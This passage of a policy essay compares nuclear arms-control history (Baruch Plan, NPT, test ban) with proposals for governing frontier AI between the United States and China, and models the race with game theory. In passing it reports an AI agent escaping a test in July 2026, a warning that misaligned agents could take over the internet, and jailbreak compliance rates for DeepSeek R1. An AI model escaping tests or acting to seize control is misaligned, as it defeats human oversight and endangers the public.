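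Neither government could accept the order of steps the other proposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors, surrender its uranium to an authority in which America's friends had a majority, and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its one great military advantage in return for a Soviet promise that nobody could check, because the country was closed. A UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet cooperation, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

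Better drafting probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Truman told Baruch that the United States should not give up its atomic weapons until it was sure that others could not arm.

A halt to AI development would be easier for the United States and China to time, because both could stop on the same day and neither would have to destroy anything first. But each would keep the models and chips it had on that day, and whichever country had the better ones would keep that advantage for as long as the halt lasted.

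### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop a sixth from doing so. Together they wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The countries they wanted to bind demanded something in return, and the treaty's main articles set out the exchange.

Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping any other state make them. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to make or receive such weapons, or seek help making them. Article III requires those parties, but not the five, to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and no party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to them without safeguards. Article IV recognises every party's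 right to peaceful nuclear energy, and countries able to share the technology are supposed to do so. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it could join as a nuclear-weapon state. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The cut-off is arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a country met it. It doesn't depend on how a country is governed, and it gave the same status to a communist dictatorship and a parliamentary democracy because both already had the bomb.

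India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and remains its most persistent critic. Jaswant Singh, later India's foreign minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Pakistan stayed out because India did, and Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, built up a plutonium programme while a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X allows any party to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

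The non-nuclear states originally had some leverage over Article VI because the treaty was to last for 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and lost the chance to let it lapse. In 2017, 122 countries, tired of waiting for the five to disarm, adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

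### What the treaty achieved

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states. South Korea had begun work towards a bomb before American pressure led it to ratify the treaty in 1975.

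The treaty was only part of the reason Kennedy's forecast was wrong, but probably a large part. It gave each country some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs either, and it made a secret programme a violation of law that others could act on. American security guarantees also made a national bomb less necessary for South Korea, Japan and much of Europe, and bomb material is difficult to make.

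The record on disarmament is worse. The world's stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended, but the trend has since reversed. China is expanding its arsenal, and Perry World House reports that President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its own. Countries that gave up the option of a bomb in 1970 can fairly complain that the five recognized nuclear powers have not kept their promise to work toward disarmament.

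Non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can also complain that countries that stayed out did well. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell India reactors and fuel, although it had never signed the treaty and had kept its weapons. This weakened the NPT's central bargain, in which countries were meant to get access to nuclear technology in return for renouncing the bomb.

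Nearly every government has decided that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though unequal, is better than no treaty, but they might not accept a similar arrangement for AI. A country can be as rich and healthy without nuclear weapons as with them, but without advanced AI it might fall behind in medicine, science, industry and defence all at once. Countries asked to give up advanced AI would therefore want much more in return than the access to civilian nuclear technology that the NPT offers. A two-tier AI treaty would also have to bar the states allowed to keep the technology from sharing it, as Article I of the NPT does for nuclear weapons, and that would rule out publishing the weights of a frontier model.

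### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case that particular states should lead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and delay their adversaries by denying them chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and would offer a share in AI's benefits to those that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to accept the same offer than to compete.

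A lead would also allow time for safety work. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its own systems safe. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges the American government to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers by 2028, through stricter export controls and action against the distillation of American models in China.

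The company's main argument is about political power. Dictators have always depended on people to watch and arrest others, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could do much of this work, and a regime with enough of it might have little to fear from its own police or soldiers. China already uses facial recognition and biometric data to control the population of Xinjiang. A government that led in AI could strengthen repression at home, sell the tools to others and apply each new military capability within weeks.

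Anthropic also argues that a close race would make companies in both countries release models with less testing. It doubts that Chinese developers would be careful, since only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse, but much weaker evidence that American developers could control a superintelligence. The most serious known escape from a test, in July 2026, involved OpenAI's agents.

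Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, returns to the coalition. The Decoder's article about the essay, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, describes an alliance whose members share supply chains and keep adversaries out. Amodei compares a country with advanced AI fighting one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

By September, Amodei also wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "pacing", which means deliberately slowing progress without halting it, in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would try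 to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can check compliance.

In his essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He says those projects would take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they succeeded they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. In November he put it more strongly, saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the essay's passage on China and disputes it.

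Amodei expects that even an extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the risk. But most estimates put the American lead over China at six months to a year, so by his own rule the democracies could slow down for as long as he would like only if they first lengthened their lead or persuaded China to slow down too.

### Keeping it from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, instead applies non-proliferation to terrorists and other groups that could use AI to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. For rival powers, it proposes deterrence, in which they hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

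The paper recommends three kinds of protection. Governments would track AI chips to keep smugglers from diverting them. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft, including by their own employees. They would also build safeguards into the models and check the identity of customers who wanted help with dangerous subjects such as virology. These measures resemble those that keep uranium and nerve agents away from terrorists.

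This proposal would require less of China than Amodei's does. It would let several great powers keep advanced AI, and China has as much reason as the United States to fear a man-made epidemic. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that Washington and Moscow supported nuclear non-proliferation together while competing for allies, reactor sales and military advantage. It recommends that the United States reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government. That reassurance would be hard to combine with Amodei's plan to isolate China until it accepts terms.

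Non-proliferation of this kind would do little to prevent loss of control, because the recognised powers would still build the most dangerous systems. It would also become harder to enforce as algorithmic progress increased the number of groups to monitor.

### Objections to possession by a few

An AI that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Ryan (2026) points out in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that belonging to an alliance would not protect a country from a failure of control or an engineered disease. Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them.

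Amodei could answer that careful builders are less likely to lose control of their AI. How much this matters depends on how difficult control is. If it is easy, almost any developer will manage it, and the main concern becomes the owner's political character. If it is difficult but possible with a year or two of extra work, a careful leading developer could prevent disaster. If it is beyond anyone's present abilities, as Scher and colleagues believe, a democratic coalition would lose control just as a dictatorship would. The case for a coalition is therefore strongest if control is difficult but possible, and nobody has good evidence that it is.

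The countries left out would also have little reason to obey. Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, argues that governing a global risk requires inspectors who can look wherever the danger is, and rules that people accept because they helped make them. A coalition would struggle to get its adversaries to admit inspectors or accept its rules. He adds that the NPT and the IAEA were designed to include rivals as well as allies.

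China has rejected the idea of an exclusive group of countries with advanced AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes forming ideological blocs to hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation open to developing countries. This position serves China's interest in getting American chips. China also took a similar position on nuclear weapons before it was secure in its own arsenal. It denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud meant to preserve a monopoly, tested its first bomb the next year, and joined the NPT only in 1992.

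Many middle powers fear dependence more than superintelligence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips. Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy freely, while most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Israel, would have faced a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 leading chips over several years. Poland and the European Commission objected, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May before it took effect. Washington had placed friendly governments in a lower tier without giving them a part in the decision.

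Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum a year later that his country was working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (dominant powers and giant cloud companies). A coalition could win over such countries by guaranteeing them access to its models and some influence over its rules. Poorer countries would still have only what others chose to give them. Ryan observes that the June essay mentions them once, as recipients of benefits, although many of them are especially exposed to an attack because their hospitals and cyber defences are weak.

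Amodei accepts that the leading country might also abuse its power, even if it was a democracy when it took the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that in January 2026 he wanted absolute prohibitions on mass surveillance and propaganda by democratic governments against their own citizens. He was less categorical about autonomous weapons, but worried that they would leave too few "fingers on the button", because a drone army can carry out an order without the consent of any soldiers. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and the expertise and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

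He deserves credit for these warnings, but his remedy might not work. A ban on domestic surveillance depends on courts, legislatures and elections strong enough to restrain whoever has the AI, and they could easily turn a decisive advantage over foreign rivals against domestic opponents. The NPT used a cutoff date to determine which states counted as nuclear powers, but a coalition of democracies would have to judge each member's politics and decide what to do if a member with powerful AI stopped holding fair elections.

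### Whether rivals sign only as equals

Amodei wants a lead partly because he thinks it would help democracies negotiate. Anthropic also expects talks on AI safety to go best while the United States has a large advantage. The history of arms control supports this idea somewhat, but less than its advocates think.

Chris McGuire worked on Russian arms control in Trump's first administration and on Chinese AI policy under President Biden. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that rivals have limited their strategic weapons only when they were about equal, or when one of them had concluded that it could not win. In his view, no leading state has ever signed away its overall advantage, and no state that was behind has accepted limits on catching up while it still hoped to.

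The main American-Soviet treaties fit this pattern fairly well. SALT II in 1979, START in 1991 and New START in 2010 set equal limits. The 1972 agreement on missiles let the Soviet Union keep more launchers but did not limit warheads per missile, where the Americans were ahead. The treaty on missile defences set identical limits in a field where the United States had better technology and the Soviet Union had deployed more.

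The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was unequal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty did not cover sea-based and air-launched missiles, in which the United States led. According to McGuire, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had concluded that his country could no longer afford the arms race.

The 1963 test ban is harder to explain as a treaty between equals. The United States had roughly 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. McGuire stresses that the limits were identical and that both countries had already tested a great deal. But that shows only that they had an equal need for atmospheric tests. This was enough for a treaty because the Soviet Union could keep testing underground and building more bombs. China and France, which were further behind and still needed atmospheric tests, refused to sign. So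 a state that is well behind may accept a limit that still leaves it a way to catch up.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also complicates the argument. It limited British, American and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Britain, long the dominant naval power, accepted equality with the United States, and Japan accepted third place. McGuire could reply that Britain could not afford to outbuild the Americans and that Japan knew it could not win. But if every unequal treaty counts as proof that the weaker side had given up, the rule can hardly be wrong and is less useful for predicting when a government will sign. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936.

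The two countries' relative position in AI is also hard to measure. McGuire puts American laboratories six months to a year ahead of China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the more important advantage is in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. Bauschard notes that China might still lead in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in factories and hospitals. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, so a gap of a year or less looks close to parity by nuclear standards. Such a gap would matter more if AI systems could soon improve themselves rapidly.

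The rule applies to weapons that both sides want. If both governments came to agree with Sobel, the British MP, that no country could wield a superintelligence, the country in the lead could renounce it without loss. The United States abandoned biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same, partly because its generals saw little use for them. But a treaty that also limited the useful models just short of superintelligence would still face the problem McGuire describes.

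### Lengthening the lead or trading it away

McGuire concludes from this history that the United States should take steps to persuade China it will not catch up. He thinks China would then want an agreement sooner rather than later. Defence Matters reports that he wants a lead of 18 months or more, which would also give hospitals, banks and power companies time to install AI-based defences before China had comparable means of attack. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that some American policymakers want to extend the lead by up to two years before negotiating. They think China makes only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States and depends on smuggled chips and on American chips it uses remotely.

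In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect the opposite reaction. They think China will never accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They would also pressure China by threatening to throttle its AI development, but they would do so to get an agreement that slows both countries.

The two plans may begin with the same sanctions but end very differently. A threat helps a negotiator only if the other side believes that cooperation will end it. Goldstein and Salib's plan would therefore require Washington to be willing to ease the sanctions once China agreed to slow down. If Washington instead aimed to stay ahead for good, as Amodei and McGuire seem to intend, China would gain little by signing.

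China rejected both the test ban and the NPT in the 1960s, when it was far poorer than it is now and much further behind the United States. This supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. Gorbachev's decision supports McGuire's, but Gorbachev made it after four decades of competition, when the Soviet economy was failing. China has a strong economy and still believes that it can overtake the United States, as McGuire himself says.

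Building up a lead before negotiating may also take too long. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet. If he is even roughly right, an American government that spent two years extending its lead before negotiating might reach the most dangerous period without an agreement.

The attempt could also provoke a crisis. Bauschard warns that a large American lead might make Chinese leaders think they were running out of time to act, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report which suggested that they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American projects if they thought AGI was near. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise argues that American policy risks a conflict while undoing progress towards a global framework.

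Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its overall position. As AI systems take over more research, a country with more computing power can run more artificial researchers and more experiments at once, and can put more AI to work in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. One objection he considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If four American companies each had a quarter of the nation's total and China combined all of its own, each company would still have a little over twice as much as China. That margin is comfortable, but much smaller than the national lead of nine to one, and it would shrink if export controls failed.

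In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. He would have it pause AI research as soon as possible, giving up some of its lead to gain time and win China's trust by showing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. McGuire would expect China to use the pause to catch up. That might bring the two countries closer to the equality that he says treaties need, but he does not want to give up the American lead to get it.

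China also has its own reasons to want limits. Mahmood reports that the head of its intelligence service has called AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubted its control over the most advanced models, it might concentrate on simpler AI in weapons and factories and try to stop the United States from turning its better models into practical power. A Chinese government in that position might accept a ban on superintelligence while still behind, if the ban applied equally to the Americans.

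Export controls are useful pressure because they give the United States something to offer in negotiations and may make a Chinese victory seem less likely. But the American government would do better to start negotiating while its lead is modest than to wait for an overwhelming one. The history of naval and nuclear arms suggests that a rising power will refuse an agreement that keeps it in second place, or leave the agreement when it can.

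### A shared project or a shared ban

Joint ownership has been proposed again, this time for AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti (who now runs ControlAI) and Claire Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Governments would stop everyone else from training AI with more than a set amount of computing. The plan closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority and has the same advantage, which is that any large training run outside the consortium would be a violation.

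Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have proposed a less equal model based on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. Countries had votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with about 61%. Such a body would suit the United States better than an equal one and would still give its allies a real share. It would suit China much less; the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation.

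A joint laboratory would remove some of the pressure to race, but Scher and colleagues reject it because it would still build the dangerous system. Its members would also be tempted to copy the weights and leave. Ryan instead proposes an international body that certifies the most dangerous systems and can restrict them, but does not build or own any. This would avoid both problems but would leave the systems in national hands.

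The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids superintelligence to everyone, including the United States and China, which makes its prohibition fairer than the NPT's. The two countries would face the same training limits as Brazil or Kenya, and the drafters admit that the United States would lose its technological lead. Other countries would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as Article IV of the NPT promises peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions.

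Control of the agreement would be much less equal, because the United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs it. The two countries could later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI, possibly including the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines. The drafters want a small council because the rules may have to change quickly and because no ban can work without the United States and China. The drafters estimate that if only these two countries stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

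Most governments would give up the technology under rules that two rivals could change without them. India might call this another kind of apartheid, though its case would be weaker than it was against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, since the council's members could not keep the banned technology either. Smaller countries could reasonably ask for rotating seats on the council or a vote on any change to the limits.

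The council would also be weak against cheating by one of its founders. Neither of its two members could outvote the other, so each would in effect have the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The draft specifically provides for the United States and China to monitor each other with their own intelligence services, which would help either country discover a violation. That country could then confront the violator, but it could not get the council to rule against it.

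## Why rivals keep building what they fear

Many of the people building the most capable AI systems say the work is dangerous, but they carry on because they expect somebody less careful to finish it if they stop. In this race dynamic, each developer goes faster than it thinks safe because it expects its rivals to do the same. This occurs between companies and between states. A treaty could end it only by changing what each side expects of the other or what each gains by building.

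### Companies and governments

OpenAI's founders started the lab in 2015 partly to keep Google from controlling the first AGI. Some of its employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Each group meant to offer a safer alternative but also added a competitor. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) recounts that in 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

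By September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, warns that their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. A company that slows down alone soon loses customers, investors and researchers to the others. If a company hurries and causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on people outside it, so even a company without competitors might take more risk than the public would accept.

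*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on the effects of speed. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser on AGI readiness, argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the results will grow from faulty products to catastrophic failures. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, is more worried about a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge their rivals' progress. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable.

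A government can stop a race among companies on its territory by ordering them all to slow down on the same day, so that none falls behind the others. The usual objection is that foreign companies would keep going. Casar, the co-sponsor of the American bill, told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so each government would have to decide that stopping is in its own interest.

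### Two games and one example

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its standard games describe the problem, and they have different solutions.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by building, no matter what the rival does, but both are better off if neither builds than if both do. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each gains by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent. A promise to halt is unreliable in this game because each side would gain by breaking it, even if it knew the other would keep it.

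In an assurance game, each player prefers to halt if it is sure its rival will halt, and builds only because it fears the rival will build. The game is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think competition over AI resembles this game more than a race. But the shared reward they have in mind is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes and partly the gains from trade, which two countries could secure without banning anything.

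An example with invented numbers shows how the two games differ. Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or halt. If both halt, each gets 0. A country that builds it first and keeps control gets 100, while the other gets −50. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 1,000. The probability of catastrophe is *q* when only one country builds. When both race, it is *p*, which is higher because both hurry. If they avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

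A lone builder can then expect 100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, or 100 − 1,100*q*. A country that halts while its rival builds can expect −50 − 950*q*. In a race, winning and losing average 25, so each country can expect 25 − 1,025*p*.

| One country's choice | *q* = 5%, *p* = 7.5% | *q* = 10%, *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Halts, and the rival halts | 0 | 0 |
| Builds, and the rival halts | 45 | −10 |
| Builds, and the rival builds | −51.9 | −128.8 |
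| Halts, and the rival builds | −97.5 | −145 |

When *q* is 5%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building whatever its rival does, because it expects 45 rather than 0 if the rival halts, and −51.9 rather than −97.5 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and expect to lose 51.9, although each would get 0 if both halted. When *q* is 10%, they are in an assurance game. A country that is sure its rival will halt also halts, because it would expect to lose 10 by building alone, but it still does better to build if it expects its rival to build. The game changes from one type to the other at *q* = 1/11, or about 9.1%, where a lone builder expects to gain nothing.

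If the risk is high enough, a country should halt even while its rival builds, because joining the race would add more danger than a chance of winning is worth. If *p* is always one and a half times *q*, that threshold is about 12.8%. Below about 1.6%, both countries prefer the race to a mutual halt, so neither wants a treaty.

The example also shows how confident each country must be that its rival will halt. When *q* is 10%, a country should halt if it thinks the rival is at least 62% likely to do so. When *q* is 12%, a 12% chance is enough, but close to the switching point the country needs near certainty. Inspections could provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone would not be enough, because each country would cheat even if it were sure the other would halt. The treaty would also need to impose an expected penalty of more than 45 for cheating.

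### Disagreement about the danger

Suppose an American president believes that *q* is 5% and a Chinese leader believes that it is 10%. The president will build regardless of what China does. The Chinese leader would gladly join a halt but can see that the Americans will not, so China builds too. One optimistic leader is therefore enough to start a race. The two governments might argue for years about inspectors and broken promises when they actually disagree about how dangerous the AI is.

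AI researchers are divided in the same way. In the 2023 survey, 38% of them put the risk at 10% or more. With the payoffs in the example, that group would expect a lone builder to lose, and most of the others would expect it to gain.

People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma often treat this as a fact about technology or about China. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the race is one. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from a philosophy group at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that a halt can serve a state's own interest under identifiable conditions, and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. In the example, the condition is a risk of catastrophe above one in eleven, but that figure depends on the payoffs. If a catastrophe counted as −10,000, as it might for someone who thinks it would mean human extinction,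 halting would become the better choice at a risk of about 1%.

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, reach a similar result by modelling a different choice. Neither of the two countries in their model can halt, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. A country that speeds up alone improves its chance of being first, but speeding up by either country imposes an expected loss on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the improvement in that chance, multiplied by the difference in payoff between coming first and coming second, is greater than the loss. Otherwise, careful development by both is as stable as a race. With the invented payoffs above, coming first is worth 150 more than coming second, so a country that raised its chance from 50% to 70% would gain 30. It would speed up if it expected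 to lose less than that from the extra danger.

The RAND researchers then have the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. Each country can now punish a violation by speeding up in later rounds. This threat works best when AGI is probably far off, because many rounds remain and the ordinary returns matter more. If both governments think the prize outweighs the danger, an agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI approaches, which is a reason to negotiate early. If they come to think the danger is greater, their wish to be careful would grow as AGI approached.

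### More teams, more information, more danger

Both models treat racing as a single choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead calculates how much safety each team gives up when nobody stops. A journal published the model in 2016, and later work on AI races often starts from it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it does not, everyone suffers a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than skimping on safety. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team does not care who wins,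 and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or zero if that figure would be negative. With µ and *e* both at 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Adding teams raises the probability because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier, while a given cut in safety still improves its chances by the same amount. With two teams and µ still at 1, halving the enmity *e* reduces the probability of disaster to zero.

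Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their capabilities. With two teams and the same settings, its probability rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, and stays there if they also know each other's. When µ is 2, the probability is 0% if the teams know neither, 33% if each knows its own capability, and 42% if they also know each other's. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. If it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to take more risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster.

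Extra teams can, however, make the outcome safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. The best of many teams is probably very good, so it does not need to take risks. Teams that know everything about each other can also be safer than teams that know only about themselves, if enmity is low and skill matters little.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out regulators and assumes that every team calculates perfectly. But a narrow lead could plausibly have the same effect outside the model. That effect supports an argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest over a powerful military technology is. It also counts against Kreps's hope that an open race would be steadier. Greater openness might reduce the risk of wars that start from misjudgement, Kreps's main concern, while increasing the risk of the laboratory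 accidents that mainly concern Armstrong and colleagues.

Inspectors gather information about rivals, but the result is only weak evidence against inspections because the teams in the model cannot agree to stop. Evidence that a rival has shut down its large training runs has a different effect from evidence that it is three months behind. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Inspections would work best if they confirmed that each side is within the limits while revealing as little as possible about how good its models are.

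### When restraint is rational

In November 2026, law professors Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that self-interest makes mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they added that governments can constrain the development of frontier models in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

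Whether they are right depends on the payoffs. In the example, a government that trusts its rival to halt should also halt if the risk is 10%. If the risk is 5%, it should build unless penalties or the fear of retaliation change the calculation. A government that thinks the danger is small could therefore agree with Martin and Kelly that a mutual halt would be best for both countries and still cheat on it.

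Each government also needs to believe that the other is holding back before restraint becomes rational, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She does not expect trust to develop, and instead proposes shared warning signs that both governments would use to decide when to act, and brakes that they could enforce. Her argument is compatible with Martin and Kelly's case, but depends mostly on their claim about verification.

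A mutual halt may not be worth the same to both countries, which is a harder problem. *MAD problem* cites Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, who says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made officials wary of any deal that could fix their country in second place. In the example, if a halt would freeze an American lead, it might be worth −20 to China instead of 0. At a 10% risk, building alone would be worth −10 to China, which is better than halting. China would then build regardless of what the Americans did, even though both governments agreed on how dangerous the technology was.

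Finally, restraint could be rational for a country but unattractive to the people who decide on its behalf. A president who wins the race gets the credit within one term, while much of the possible harm falls on people elsewhere or later. Companies that would lose money from a halt can lobby against it. Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds for leaders who take the danger seriously, can check on each other and accept the starting positions, but it does not show that today's leaders meet those conditions.

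### What the leaders say

President Trump's public statements describe a contest with a large prize and little danger. Speaking to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that he mocked people who say AI will kill everyone and compared them to those who warn about global warming. In the same speech, he declared that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. His treasury secretary had told the *Wall Street Journal* in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," a remark that *MAD problem* also quotes.

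If Trump believes what he said, he is in a prisoner's dilemma or, if he thinks the risk is very low, he would rather race than have both countries halt. In either case, better inspections alone would not persuade him to sign a ban. He would first have to believe that the danger is greater or the prize smaller than he now thinks. But the speech is only moderate evidence of what he would accept in private, because leaders exaggerate in public and a president who expects to bargain with China has a reason to sound unworried.

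António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had spoken less than an hour earlier and asked countries to prepare for "the responsible pacing of AI". A new UN scientific report supported him, warning of what Borenstein describes as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. In the example, though, a slight risk leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma unless the harm from the catastrophe is far more than ten times the value of the prize. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he favoured cooperation. Most countries at the meeting had no chance of winning the race, which makes it easier for them to want it to end.

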